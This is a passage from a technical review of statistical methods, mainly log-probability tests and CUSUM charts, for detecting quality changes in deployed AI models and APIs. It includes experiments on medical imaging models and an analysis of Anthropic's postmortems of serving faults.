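A company that rents a model through an API (the interface its software uses to send requests to the model) can't inspect the provider's servers, but it can check whether the model still computes the same probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) do this by sending the single letter "x" as a prompt, asking for one token of output, and recording the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some providers return on request.

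These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the method takes several samples from each of two periods and averages the log probability of each token within each period. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages. A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the samples between the periods and recalculates the statistic to show how large a difference chance alone could produce. A real change is likely if few shuffles give a difference as large as the original.

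Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. Some copies had up to 512 steps of extra training, while others had random noise added to their weights or some weights removed. The table gives each method's detection score, the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

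| Method | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is clear, but the advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 against 0.802 to 0.944).

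Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 live endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, every hour for up to about four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them on models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details. The number of false alarms is therefore unknown, but the rule was strict. It flagged a change only when the difference between one day's samples and the previous day's was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A rule like this will miss gradual changes, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM charts as a possible improvement.

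If the token probabilities changed around the date the quality chart gives, a change by the provider is the most likely cause. If they didn't, the operator should look first at the system prompt, the retrieval step and the users. But the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a test that uses a single letter won't reveal a fault that affects only long conversations. The method also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned.

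For the other services, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called B3IT that uses only the output text. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives the same first token for the same prompt, but with a border input, tiny rounding differences make it switch between the two. Even a small change to the model breaks the tie and stops the switching.

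To find border inputs, B3IT sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and each later check needs only three samples per prompt. Its detection score was 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at the same price.

In a trial, B3IT checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

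### Whether the change made the answers worse

Tests this sensitive will detect many changes that users wouldn't notice. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) studied models compressed to four bits per weight that answer questions about images. The compression shifted the models' underlying scores for "yes" and "no", but accuracy barely changed and only 265 of 9,000 answers differed.

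An operator with access to both versions of a model can estimate how often its most probable token has changed by measuring the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two versions' token probabilities. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with the originals and found that this distance was close to the share of positions where the most probable token changed. A distance of 0.03 therefore means that the most probable token has changed at about 3% of positions, though not necessarily for the worse.

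Accuracy alone can also hide harm. Suppose a model answers 870 of 1,000 fixed questions correctly both before and after an update, but 60 answers have changed from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right. Neither the mean chart nor a variance chart of the pass/fail results shows a change, because accuracy is still 87% and the variance of pass/fail results depends only on accuracy. But the 60 new errors could all be in answers to medical questions.

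A paired comparison matches the old and new results for each question to find these flips, which go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains that the flip rate is the sum of the rates of these two changes, while the change in accuracy is their difference.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted flips, meaning answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, after an automatic tool revised the prompts of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. In five of nine set-ups, there were at least five times as many flips as the net change in correct answers. On 49 questions about hearsay in US law, one model gained one correct answer overall with 13 flips, and the other lost one with 17. On 393 general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o mini gained eight correct answers overall, from 31 new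 correct answers and 23 new errors.

Updating the model itself has the same effect. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of successive open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but every new version failed some programming problems that the old one had solved. On one set of problems, the old versions solved 121 to 296, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those.

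McNemar's test checks whether the flips favour one direction. It ignores questions whose result stayed the same and treats each flip as a coin toss. In Mitra and Mahmud's general-knowledge example, a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 31 to 23 about a third of the time, so the net gain of eight could easily be due to chance. *RAGFlip* (2026) uses the same test to compare two replacements for the retrieval step by the queries each one breaks.

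The test can't show whether there are more flips than usual, because 60 in each direction would give a balanced result. To find out, the operator needs to know how many results flip when the model hasn't changed. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed decision models, discusses measuring the flips caused by restarts, batch changes and different serving software so that researchers can subtract them. A simple version is to run the old model twice. If 30 of the 1,000 results differ between its two runs and 120 differ between the old model and the new one, the update probably caused most of the 120 flips.

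The operator can also chart the flips by comparing each day's results with a stored reference run and counting each mismatch as an error. The chart for refusal flags then works with the new rates. If 3% of results normally differ and the operator wants to detect a rise to 12%, a threshold of 9 nats gives roughly one false alarm every eight months at 1,000 prompts a day. The chart would detect that rise after about 100 prompts. These figures assume that the flips are independent.

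### Rolling back or accepting the change

If the cause is a recent release and the answers are worse, the obvious response is to roll it back. Rolling it back for a small share of traffic first tests the diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, scores for that share should recover while the rest stay low. But a rollback also undoes the release's improvements. In Mitra and Mahmud's example, restoring the old general-knowledge prompt would fix 23 answers and break 31.

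Sheng and Lu tried a partial rollback, in which the old model handled the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to get worse answers from the new one. In the three cases they describe, the better of two warning signals caught about 30% to 40% of the new errors. But the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly, so only one case had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so an operator will probably do worse.

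Xie lists other possible responses, including human review and suspending a single feature. Suspension is a good choice when the repair will take days and the split has shown that the fault affects only one feature.

If the change is harmless or an improvement, the operator can accept it and set a new baseline. The method in *A CUSUM approach to the detection of copy-number neutral loss of heterozygosity* (2017), which looks for changes along a DNA sequence, restarts the chart at the estimated change point and treats the new distribution as the baseline. This works well in genetics because the method specifies both distributions in advance. A chatbot operator has to estimate the new distribution, and should leave out the values up to the alarm because they exaggerate the shift. The operator can use a self-starting chart until about four weeks of new data are available. Xie points out that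 any guarantees about the model's confidence may also need recalculating.

When an alarm has no obvious cause, calling it false and resetting the sum to zero does little harm if the baseline stays the same, because a real change will set off the alarm again. On the chart with one false alarm every 90 days, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 13 hours to set off another alarm, while the chance of another false alarm within a day is about 1%. A second alarm within a day is therefore strong evidence that the first was real.

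Recalculating the baseline from recent data is dangerous because it can build the fault into the baseline, and the chart then stops signalling it. If an operator does this every quarter after an unexplained fall of 0.1 points, quality drops by 0.4 points in a year, yet the chart looks normal after each reset. Operators should therefore recalculate the baseline only when they know what caused the change, such as a release or a change in the users, and have decided that the new behaviour is acceptable.

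Operators should log alarms they can't explain as unexplained, not as false. A chart with an ARL0 of 90 days should produce about four false alarms a year. Ten or more would occur by chance in about 1% of years, so an operator who counts ten in a year should check for a bad baseline or an increase in variance before raising the threshold.

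## How CUSUM monitoring has performed on AI systems in experiments

Most of the run lengths so far come from formulas or simulated numbers. Researchers have also run CUSUMs on the outputs of real AI models, mainly in medical imaging, where doctors' findings supply the correct answers. They usually introduced the change themselves, because measuring a detection delay requires knowing when the change happened.

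### A filter on mammograms

In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024), a team led by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a competition-winning breast cancer detection model. They used only cancer-free exams and charted the model's specificity, the share of these exams that it correctly classifies as negative. Each stream had 100 exams a day for 120 days. From day 61, they passed every image through a median filter, which smooths out noise.

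The filter raised specificity from 0.837 to 0.876. The daily values had a standard deviation of 0.025, so this was a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations. The results are averages over 1,000 streams:

| k | h | Detection delay (days) | Time between false alarms (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 | 285 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 | 990 |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 | 14,979 |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 | No false alarms |

The charts with k = 0.5 have shorter delays only because they allow more false alarms. By Siegmund's formula, a chart with k = 0.5 and as few false alarms as the third chart would take about 8.0 days to detect the change, compared with 7.6 for the third chart. The figure of 14,979 days is rough because it is based on about four false alarms in 1,000 streams of 60 unchanged days.

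The formula gives 169 and 469 days between false alarms for the first two charts, so the real images produced fewer false alarms than independent normal values would. One likely reason is that each stream used an exam at most once, so a day with unusually easy exams left slightly harder ones for the other days, and the daily values evened out.

The alarm in this experiment signalled an apparent improvement, a rise in specificity. But a filter that blurred small tumours could also raise specificity by making the model call more exams negative. Only a chart of sensitivity, the share of cancers that the model finds, would show that it was missing more of them.

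Prathapan and colleagues also ran CUSUMs on two kinds of simulated data. One was a stream of normally distributed values whose mean fell from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The other was the AUC of a small neural network, which fell by the same amount when they changed the network's input data. AUC is the chance that the network scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

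| k | h | Delay, normal values | Delay, AUC | Time between false alarms, normal values | Time between false alarms, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 26.5 | 25.7 | 404 | 468 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 37.2 | 39.4 | 1,251 | 474 |
| 1 | 4 | 184 | 160 | 8,197 | 1,038 |
| 1 | 5 | 424 | 387 | 62,519 | 9,935 |

The delays for the AUC are close to those for normally distributed values, but in three of the four rows false alarms are between two and a half and eight times as frequent, probably because AUC values aren't quite normally distributed. An operator who compared only the delays with theory would conclude that the normal approximation worked well.

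### The FDA's monitoring tool

The FDA has turned this method into a free program called AIM-CU. According to the *AIM-CU documentation*, the user enters an acceptable false alarm rate, and the program calculates the chart's settings and estimates how long the chart will take to detect a shift of a given size. The program runs in a few seconds on an ordinary computer. The documentation warns that using it doesn't confer any regulatory advantage.

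AIM-CU charts rises and falls in the mean of a performance metric. Its defaults are k = 0.5 and h = 4, far more sensible than the k of 0.005 in the Menelaus library. It has no chart for variance, so a hospital that relied on it alone could miss a change in variance when the mean stays the same.

A follow-up study, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026), applied CUSUM to the share of mammography exams that a model classifies as negative, which can be calculated without knowing the diagnoses. CUSUM detected a shift of 1.5 standard deviations within 5 days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. The study also found that CUSUM can be robust to non-normal data when tuned to small shifts. That fits the AUC results, where performance degraded most at k = 1. A chart with a small k adds up more values before an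 alarm, and sums of many values are closer to normal.

### A change in the mix of patients

Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, changed the mix of patients but not the model or the images. They charted sensitivity over 200 batches of 1,000 mammograms, drawn at random from a hospital dataset. After batch 100, they raised one group's share of each batch by 30 percentage points. The threshold was four standard deviations.

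When the added patients were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, the chart raised one false alarm and detected the change after one batch. When the added patients were women aged 80 or over, it raised four false alarms and took two batches to detect the change.

These delays are surprisingly short. Only about 34 mammograms in a typical batch are positive, so the measured sensitivity varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The model's sensitivity was 68% overall and 51% for white women aged 80 or over. If 51% is typical of the whole age group, the extra patients would lower the overall figure by about 5 points. That is less than the chart's k of 6 points, so the sum would not trend steadily towards the threshold, and an alarm after two batches is probably partly due to chance.

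Kundu and colleagues also chose k by trying 11 values, and they don't describe testing that choice on separate streams. The data for Pacific Islander women include only 67 positive mammograms, so the batches must have reused the same images many times. The experiment shows that a change in patients can set off a sensitivity chart, but its detection delays do not reliably predict those a hospital would see.

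### Chest X-rays with no planted change

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested monitoring under conditions closer to ordinary operation. They ran two commercial AI products on stored chest X-rays from two British hospital trusts without introducing any change. For each finding a product can report, such as a mass in the chest, they charted how often the product reported it, after adjusting for the patient's age and sex. This did not require knowing the correct diagnosis. They used one chart to detect a doubling of the odds that the product would report the finding, and another to detect a halving.

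Luis and colleagues set each threshold by simulating 5,000 unchanged streams, so that each chart had a 5% chance of at least one false alarm over the whole study. Across 898 X-rays at one site, the charts gave four signals, three for one product and one for the other. Neither vendor had updated its product. If each product reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts, and chance alone would produce about four signals. The researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of charts and that some signals may be due to chance.

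They also charted whether each of four readers per site agreed with the AI over 180 cases. No reader's sum crossed its limits. But when they pooled the readers at one site in a regression, they found a statistically significant increase of about 8% per session in the odds of agreement. The regression used four times as much data as any one chart, and they tested it only once, at the end, so it didn't have to allow for continuous checking. The increase might mean that readers had learned to trust a good product, or that they had stopped checking its answers.

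The team could not analyse the AI outputs from the study's second site because the monitoring platform kept raw data for only 30 days and they extracted it too late. An operator needs to keep data for much longer than that to investigate an alarm or re-estimate a baseline.

### Probabilities that no longer match outcomes

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, used a CUSUM to check whether a model's predicted probabilities still matched outcomes. It uses the ordinary log-likelihood ratio to compare each outcome's probability under the model with its probability after an assumed distortion. The distortion can shift all the log odds up or down, or stretch or shrink them, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme.

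Suppose a model gives half of its images a 90% chance of containing a vehicle and the other half a 10% chance. If the true rates become 75% and 25%, the model is overconfident, but its average prediction and the share of images with vehicles are both still 50%. A chart of the predicted probability minus the outcome would therefore average zero and not reveal the change. Charting the model's confidence in whichever answer it gave, rather than the probability of a vehicle, would reveal it. The chart for shrunken log odds gains 0.92 nats when a "90%" image contains no vehicle and loses 0.18 when it does contain one. After the change, it gains an average of about 0.09 nats per image.

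The threshold has to change over time because a run of confident predictions affects the sum differently from a run of uncertain ones. At each step, the method simulates thousands of sets of outcomes, assuming the model's probabilities are right, and updates a simulated CUSUM for each. It sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of the simulated sums exceed it, then discards those sums and continues with the rest. This keeps the chance of a false alarm about the same at every step.

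With that chance set to 1 in 200, the charts ran for an average of 205 to 234 observations before a false alarm in simulations. When Franck and colleagues doubled or halved the odds or the log odds, charts that took one prediction at a time detected the change after an average of 28 to 43 observations.

They then tested the method on a neural network that sorts small photographs into vehicles and animals. They trained it without pictures of planes or birds and corrected its probabilities to match the outcomes, then fed it 8,000 familiar images followed by 2,000 of planes and birds. With a false alarm chance of 1 in 100,000 per image, the chart for overconfidence signalled after 47 of the plane and bird images.

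At that setting, the chance of a false alarm in the first 8,000 images was only about 8%, so the lack of one is weak evidence. The change was also as abrupt as possible, since every image after the 8,000th was of an unfamiliar type. Franck and colleagues expect detection to take longer if unfamiliar types appear only occasionally.

Two of the four charts run on these images never detected the change. One was designed to detect fewer vehicles than predicted, and the other to detect probabilities that were not extreme enough. As with mean and variance charts, an operator who doesn't know the direction of the next fault needs a chart for each direction. All four charts also require the true answer for every image.

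### Long conversations

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tested CUSUM and other detectors within single conversations of 100 turns. In each turn, the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question with an exact answer, such as how many crates the warehouse then held. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 conversations. In 18 of each model's conversations, the questions became harder at scheduled points, the earliest at turn 34. In the other 12, the difficulty stayed the same to provide examples of normal behaviour.

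When the models saw the full conversation, their accuracy fell long before the questions got harder. It was about 60% in the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions stayed easy. The study therefore had no usable reference period. Accuracy was already falling during the early turns, and a baseline from later turns would be about 10%, which leaves little room to detect a further drop.

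In a version of the experiment without this problem, a program kept an exact record of the current state, such as the stock in each warehouse, and the model saw only that record and the newest message. Accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 65% to 71%, and it fell when the questions got harder. The detection rules were tuned on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to the other two models. The CUSUM of accuracy detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma.

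The early collapse can't explain these failures, because the exact record had removed it. The monitor's design partly explains them. It averaged accuracy over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40. A redesigned CUSUM, which used single answers and a baseline of turns 1 to 30, found 14 of 18 changes with Llama and 15 of 18 with Gemma. It also raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged Llama conversations, though it had raised none with GPT-4o-mini. A baseline mean estimated from 30 answers has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations, so some false alarms are unsurprising.

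The other problem is that 100 answers contain little information. If accuracy is 80%, a single right-or-wrong answer has a standard deviation of 0.4. To keep the chance of a false alarm in 100 turns at 5%, the ARL0 must be about 2,000. Siegmund's formula then gives these delays for a CUSUM designed for the exact size of the drop:

| Fall in accuracy | Average delay (turns) |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 103 |
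| 20 percentage points | 36 |
| 30 percentage points | 19 |

The harder questions lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points, so even a well-designed chart would miss many of the changes within the 33 turns allowed. Pooling six conversations at each turn let a CUSUM detect all three schedules of harder questions in both models, with one false alarm in four unchanged groups. Four groups are too few to establish the false alarm rate. An operator with thousands of simultaneous conversations can pool far more than six.

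Measures that can be computed without knowing the correct answers did worse. With the full conversation, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, while the similarity between its repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98 because it kept giving the same kind of wrong answer. An operator who took lower variation between repeats as a sign of quality would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved. A chart for falling variation might have raised an alarm, but it could not have shown whether the answers had become better or worse.

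### The start of a hallucination

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* used a natural change. Its data are 2,700 responses from language models, in which human annotators marked the words that the source documents didn't support. For each token, the detectors received 33 measurements, including the probability that the model had given the token and whether the text contradicted the source. They had to raise an alarm soon after the first unsupported token. The study set the thresholds to allow one false alarm per 100 correct tokens:

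| Method | Delay when it caught the onset (tokens) | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with fitted normal densities | About 41 | Not reported |
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Non-linear score for each token | 17.9 | 40% |
| CUSUM on a recurrent network's score | 11.5 | 24% |
| Theoretical minimum | 1.3 | Not applicable |

The textbook CUSUM performed worst. It fitted a separate normal distribution to each of the 33 measurements and treated them as independent, which described the data poorly. Each step therefore added the wrong amount of evidence, and including more measurements made the results worse. The recurrent network, which carries information forward from one token to the next, instead learned its score from labelled examples.

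Most of the improvement came from the non-linear score, which saved about 13 tokens compared with the linear score. Accumulating the evidence with a CUSUM saved another 4.5. The network's memory of earlier tokens saved about 2 more, which is within the margin of error.

The delay of 11.5 tokens covers only the 24% of onsets that the detector caught. If a miss counts as the longest possible delay, the average is 56 to 66 tokens. A typical hallucinated passage is only about 11 tokens long, so the alarm often comes after the passage has ended.

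The minimum of 1.3 tokens is uncertain. It is based on an estimate that each token provides 3.5 nats of information, which relies on the same assumption of normal distributions that made the textbook CUSUM perform so badly. A method without this assumption gives 2.8 nats and a minimum of 1.6 tokens. Both minimums are too low because they are calculated as if neighbouring tokens were independent.

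The shift in the means of the measurements accounts for only about 0.4 of those 3.5 nats, so hallucinated and correct tokens differ more in spread than in average. In a brief further test, a CUSUM based on how the measurements vary, separately and together, caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the best single-token score (95% confidence interval 3 to 10 points), with a similar delay. The gain was modest and appeared only for models with openly published weights, but the test used real language models and changes that occurred naturally.

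### How close they came to a change in variance alone

The experiments differ in how the change arose, whether the detector needed correct answers while it ran, and what it charted:

| Experiment | Source of the change | Needs correct answers | What it charted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prathapan and colleagues, mammograms | Filter added to real images | Yes | Specificity |
| Kundu and colleagues | Simulated change in patients | Yes | Sensitivity |
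| Luis and colleagues | None introduced | No | Rate of each finding, and readers' agreement |
| Franck and colleagues | New image types added | Yes | Match between probabilities and outcomes |
| *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* | Scheduled harder questions, plus a natural decline | For accuracy, but not for coherence or similarity | Averages of accuracy and other measures |
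| *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* | Natural | Only for training and testing | Scores from 33 measurements, including their spread |

The delays can't be ranked, because one observation is a day of exams in the first experiment and a token in the last. The false alarm limits also differ, ranging from one per 100 tokens to one per 100,000 images. KAISEN, described earlier, was tested on simulated changes, and it too charted a difference between average error rates.

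Only the last experiment in the table and the one on calibration charted a quantity that a change in spread directly affects. *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection*, which monitored a model that analyzes cough recordings, measured the distance between the whole distributions of the development data and later data, and ran a CUSUM on relative changes in that distance. The distance can also grow when only the spread changes, but an alarm doesn't show whether the mean or the spread was responsible.

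Tests that changed only the variance used artificial data. Chang used simulated noise, and Parakulum and Li used simulated normal values. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) included a change in variance across 100 artificial input features, which are not model outputs. We found no experiment that ran a CUSUM on real model outputs after a change in variance alone, though our search was not exhaustive.

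An experiment on changes in variance alone would need few resources. A researcher could have a model answer the same prompts many times, raise the sampling temperature halfway through, and run a mean chart and a variance chart on the answers' scores. If the higher temperature also shifted the average score, the researcher could subtract that shift from the later scores, leaving a change in spread produced by a real model.

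## What each chart would have seen in two production failures

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed reports on two periods when the quality of Claude's answers fell. Both times, users complained before the company's own tests showed a problem. The reports give the causes, the dates and some figures for the share of traffic affected, which is enough to estimate roughly how long different charts would have taken to raise an alarm.

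### Three serving faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and hardware that run its models. The first began on 5 August, when the routing software started sending some ordinary short requests to servers set up for a new one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). This initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over machines, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

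The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server once would probably reach it again with the next message. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of all Sonnet 4 requests.

The second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips made some models occasionally choose tokens that should have been very unlikely. An English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic rolled the setting back on 2 September.

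The third fault appeared after Anthropic removed a workaround for an earlier bug. Claude's software calculates next-token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chips, converted some steps to FP32. Different steps could then rank different tokens as most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped from the list of candidates. Anthropic added the workaround in December 2024. On 26 August 2025, it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. But the workaround had been hiding another bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. For some batch sizes, the shortcut returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

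### Why the tests missed them

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and engineers made spot checks and tried the change on a small "canary" group. The evaluations did not show the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding benchmark that checks only the final program will pass an answer even if the model made an error and then corrected it.

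The small share of affected requests is another likely reason. Suppose the model normally gets 80% right on a 500-question benchmark. If 0.8% of the questions reach a wrong server and all those answers fail, the score drops by 0.64 percentage points, which is less than its standard error of about 1.8 points. If 16% reach a wrong server, the score could drop by almost 13 points, but only if the benchmark uses the production routing. One of Anthropic's remedies was to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

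User reports were hard to interpret too. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that complaints that a model has got worse are often unfounded. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, says that detailed user reports helped isolate the faults.

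Besides the evaluations on production systems, Anthropic developed tests that more reliably distinguish working from broken versions of the software, and promised better tools for investigating user feedback. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and replaced the faulty shortcut with a slightly slower exact calculation.

### Three product changes in 2026

The second case involved the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes, none of which affected customers who used the API directly.

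On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the model had been slightly less intelligent at medium effort but had responded much faster. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to make old sessions cheaper to resume. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once. A bug made it delete that reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

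On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline on the evaluations chosen for the change. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

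The evaluation set was too narrow to catch the problem with the prompt line. The reasoning bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and human and automated code reviews, automated tests and everyday use by staff all missed it. Many employees were not using the public build, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. Finding its cause took more than a week.

Anthropic now plans to have more employees use the exact public version. It will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence, with a waiting period.

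The delay was costly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and others felt the company had at first blamed them for the problem.

### If 0.8% of answers get much worse

Anthropic has not published quality scores for the misrouted requests, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose an operator grades individual answers, the baseline scores are independent and normally distributed, and misrouting lowers an answer's score by 3 standard deviations. The operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 graded answers.

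Let p be the affected share and d the drop in standard deviations. The mean then falls by pd, and the variance rises from 1 to 1 + x, where x = p(1 − p)d². A mean chart and a joint chart, each designed for exactly this change, gain the following information per request:

mean chart: D = p²d²/2

joint chart: D = p²d²/2 + [x − ln(1 + x)]/2

A third option is a tail-event chart, which records only whether each score is extremely low. Here it counts scores below −3. In a normal baseline, a share q₀ = 0.00135 of scores are that low. Half of the affected requests are too, because their scores now centre on −3. The share therefore rises to

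q₁ = 0.992 × 0.00135 + 0.008 × 0.5 = 0.00534

The chart works exactly like the one for refusal flags, with a very low score in place of a refusal, and its information per request is

tail-event chart: D = q₁ ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − q₁) ln[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]

With p = 0.008 and d = 3, the three values of D are 0.00029, 0.00151 and 0.00336 nats. The logarithmic rule divides ln(100,000), or 11.5, by each of them.

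As with the refusal chart, that rule greatly overstates the delay. Tuning the threshold to the intended ARL0, as before, cuts the mean chart's delay from 40,000 requests to 8,800.

| Share affected | Threshold | Mean chart | Joint chart | Tail-event chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Logarithmic rule | 40,000 | 7,600 | 3,400 |
| 0.8% | Tuned | 8,800 | 2,700 | 1,300 |
| 16% | Logarithmic rule | 100 | 36 | 45 |
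| 16% | Tuned | 73 | 27 | About 35 |

At 0.8%, the tail-event chart is fastest because it ignores the random variation among ordinary scores. It still discards some useful information, and a chart that used the exact likelihood ratio for this fault would gain 0.0070 nats per request, about twice as much as the tail-event chart. The detection delay also depends on the cut-off. By the logarithmic rule, counting scores below −3.5 would take 2,800 requests, and counting scores below −2.5 would take 6,000.

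At 16%, the joint chart detects the fault slightly faster than the tail-event chart because it also uses moderately low scores, which add up quickly when so many requests are affected. But the fault is so obvious at that rate that the choice of chart hardly matters.

The fault rate was around 0.8% for 24 days. If an operator graded 1,000 Sonnet 4 answers an hour, an ARL0 of 100,000 would mean a false alarm about every four days, which is too often. With one false alarm every 90 days, the tuned mean chart would take about 19 hours to detect the fault, the joint chart 5 hours and the tail-event chart 2 hours. Under these assumptions, even the slowest chart would have raised an alarm more than three weeks before the load-balancing change made the fault worse. Scoring live traffic at all would have mattered much more than choosing the best chart.

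The fault would have been much harder to detect on Bedrock. With 0.18% of requests affected and an ARL0 of 100,000 requests, the tuned charts would take about 41,000, 19,000 and 9,100 requests to detect it. The mean chart's delay is 41% of its average time between false alarms, so an alarm from it would be weak evidence of a fault.

### How the tails affect false alarms

The affected traffic isn't normally distributed, since it mixes a large group of ordinary scores with a small group of very low ones. The joint chart's figure for average evidence is still correct. For this fault, the chart adds

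0.0333z² − 0.0224z − 0.0348

for each score z. The average of this expression depends only on the averages of z and z², so any two distributions with the same mean and variance produce the same average evidence.

The false alarm rate also depends on how often extreme values occur. Suppose the baseline scores follow the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution used earlier, with the same mean and variance as the normal one. When nothing is wrong, the sum falls at the same average rate but fluctuates more, so the tuned joint chart would raise a false alarm roughly every 5,000 requests instead of every 100,000.

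An unread answer that the grader scores 8 standard deviations below the mean adds about 2.3 nats to the joint chart, so a few such failures close together could set off an alarm. On the tail-event chart, every score more than 3 standard deviations below the mean adds the same 1.37 nats. Very good answers also count as evidence of the fault on the joint chart, where a score 3 standard deviations above the mean adds 0.20 nats.

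The tail-event chart requires only the baseline rate of very low scores, which the operator can measure directly. That rate is about 0.59% in the heavy-tailed data, compared with 0.135% for normally distributed scores. A chart designed for the measured rate keeps its intended ARL0, but its tuned delay rises from 1,300 requests to about 3,200 because very low scores are more common at baseline. Measuring a rare rate takes a lot of data. Among 100,000 normally distributed baseline scores, only about 135 would be below −3, which gives a relative standard error of about 9%.

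### If the damage per answer is smaller

The assumed drop of 3 standard deviations favours the tail-event chart. Many affected answers may have lost much less, because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. Suppose 0.8% of requests score only 1 standard deviation lower. By the logarithmic rule, the mean chart then needs about 360,000 requests, the joint chart 240,000 and the tail-event chart about 1.1 million. The tail-event chart takes longest because it counts scores below −3, and only 2.3% of the affected answers fall that low.

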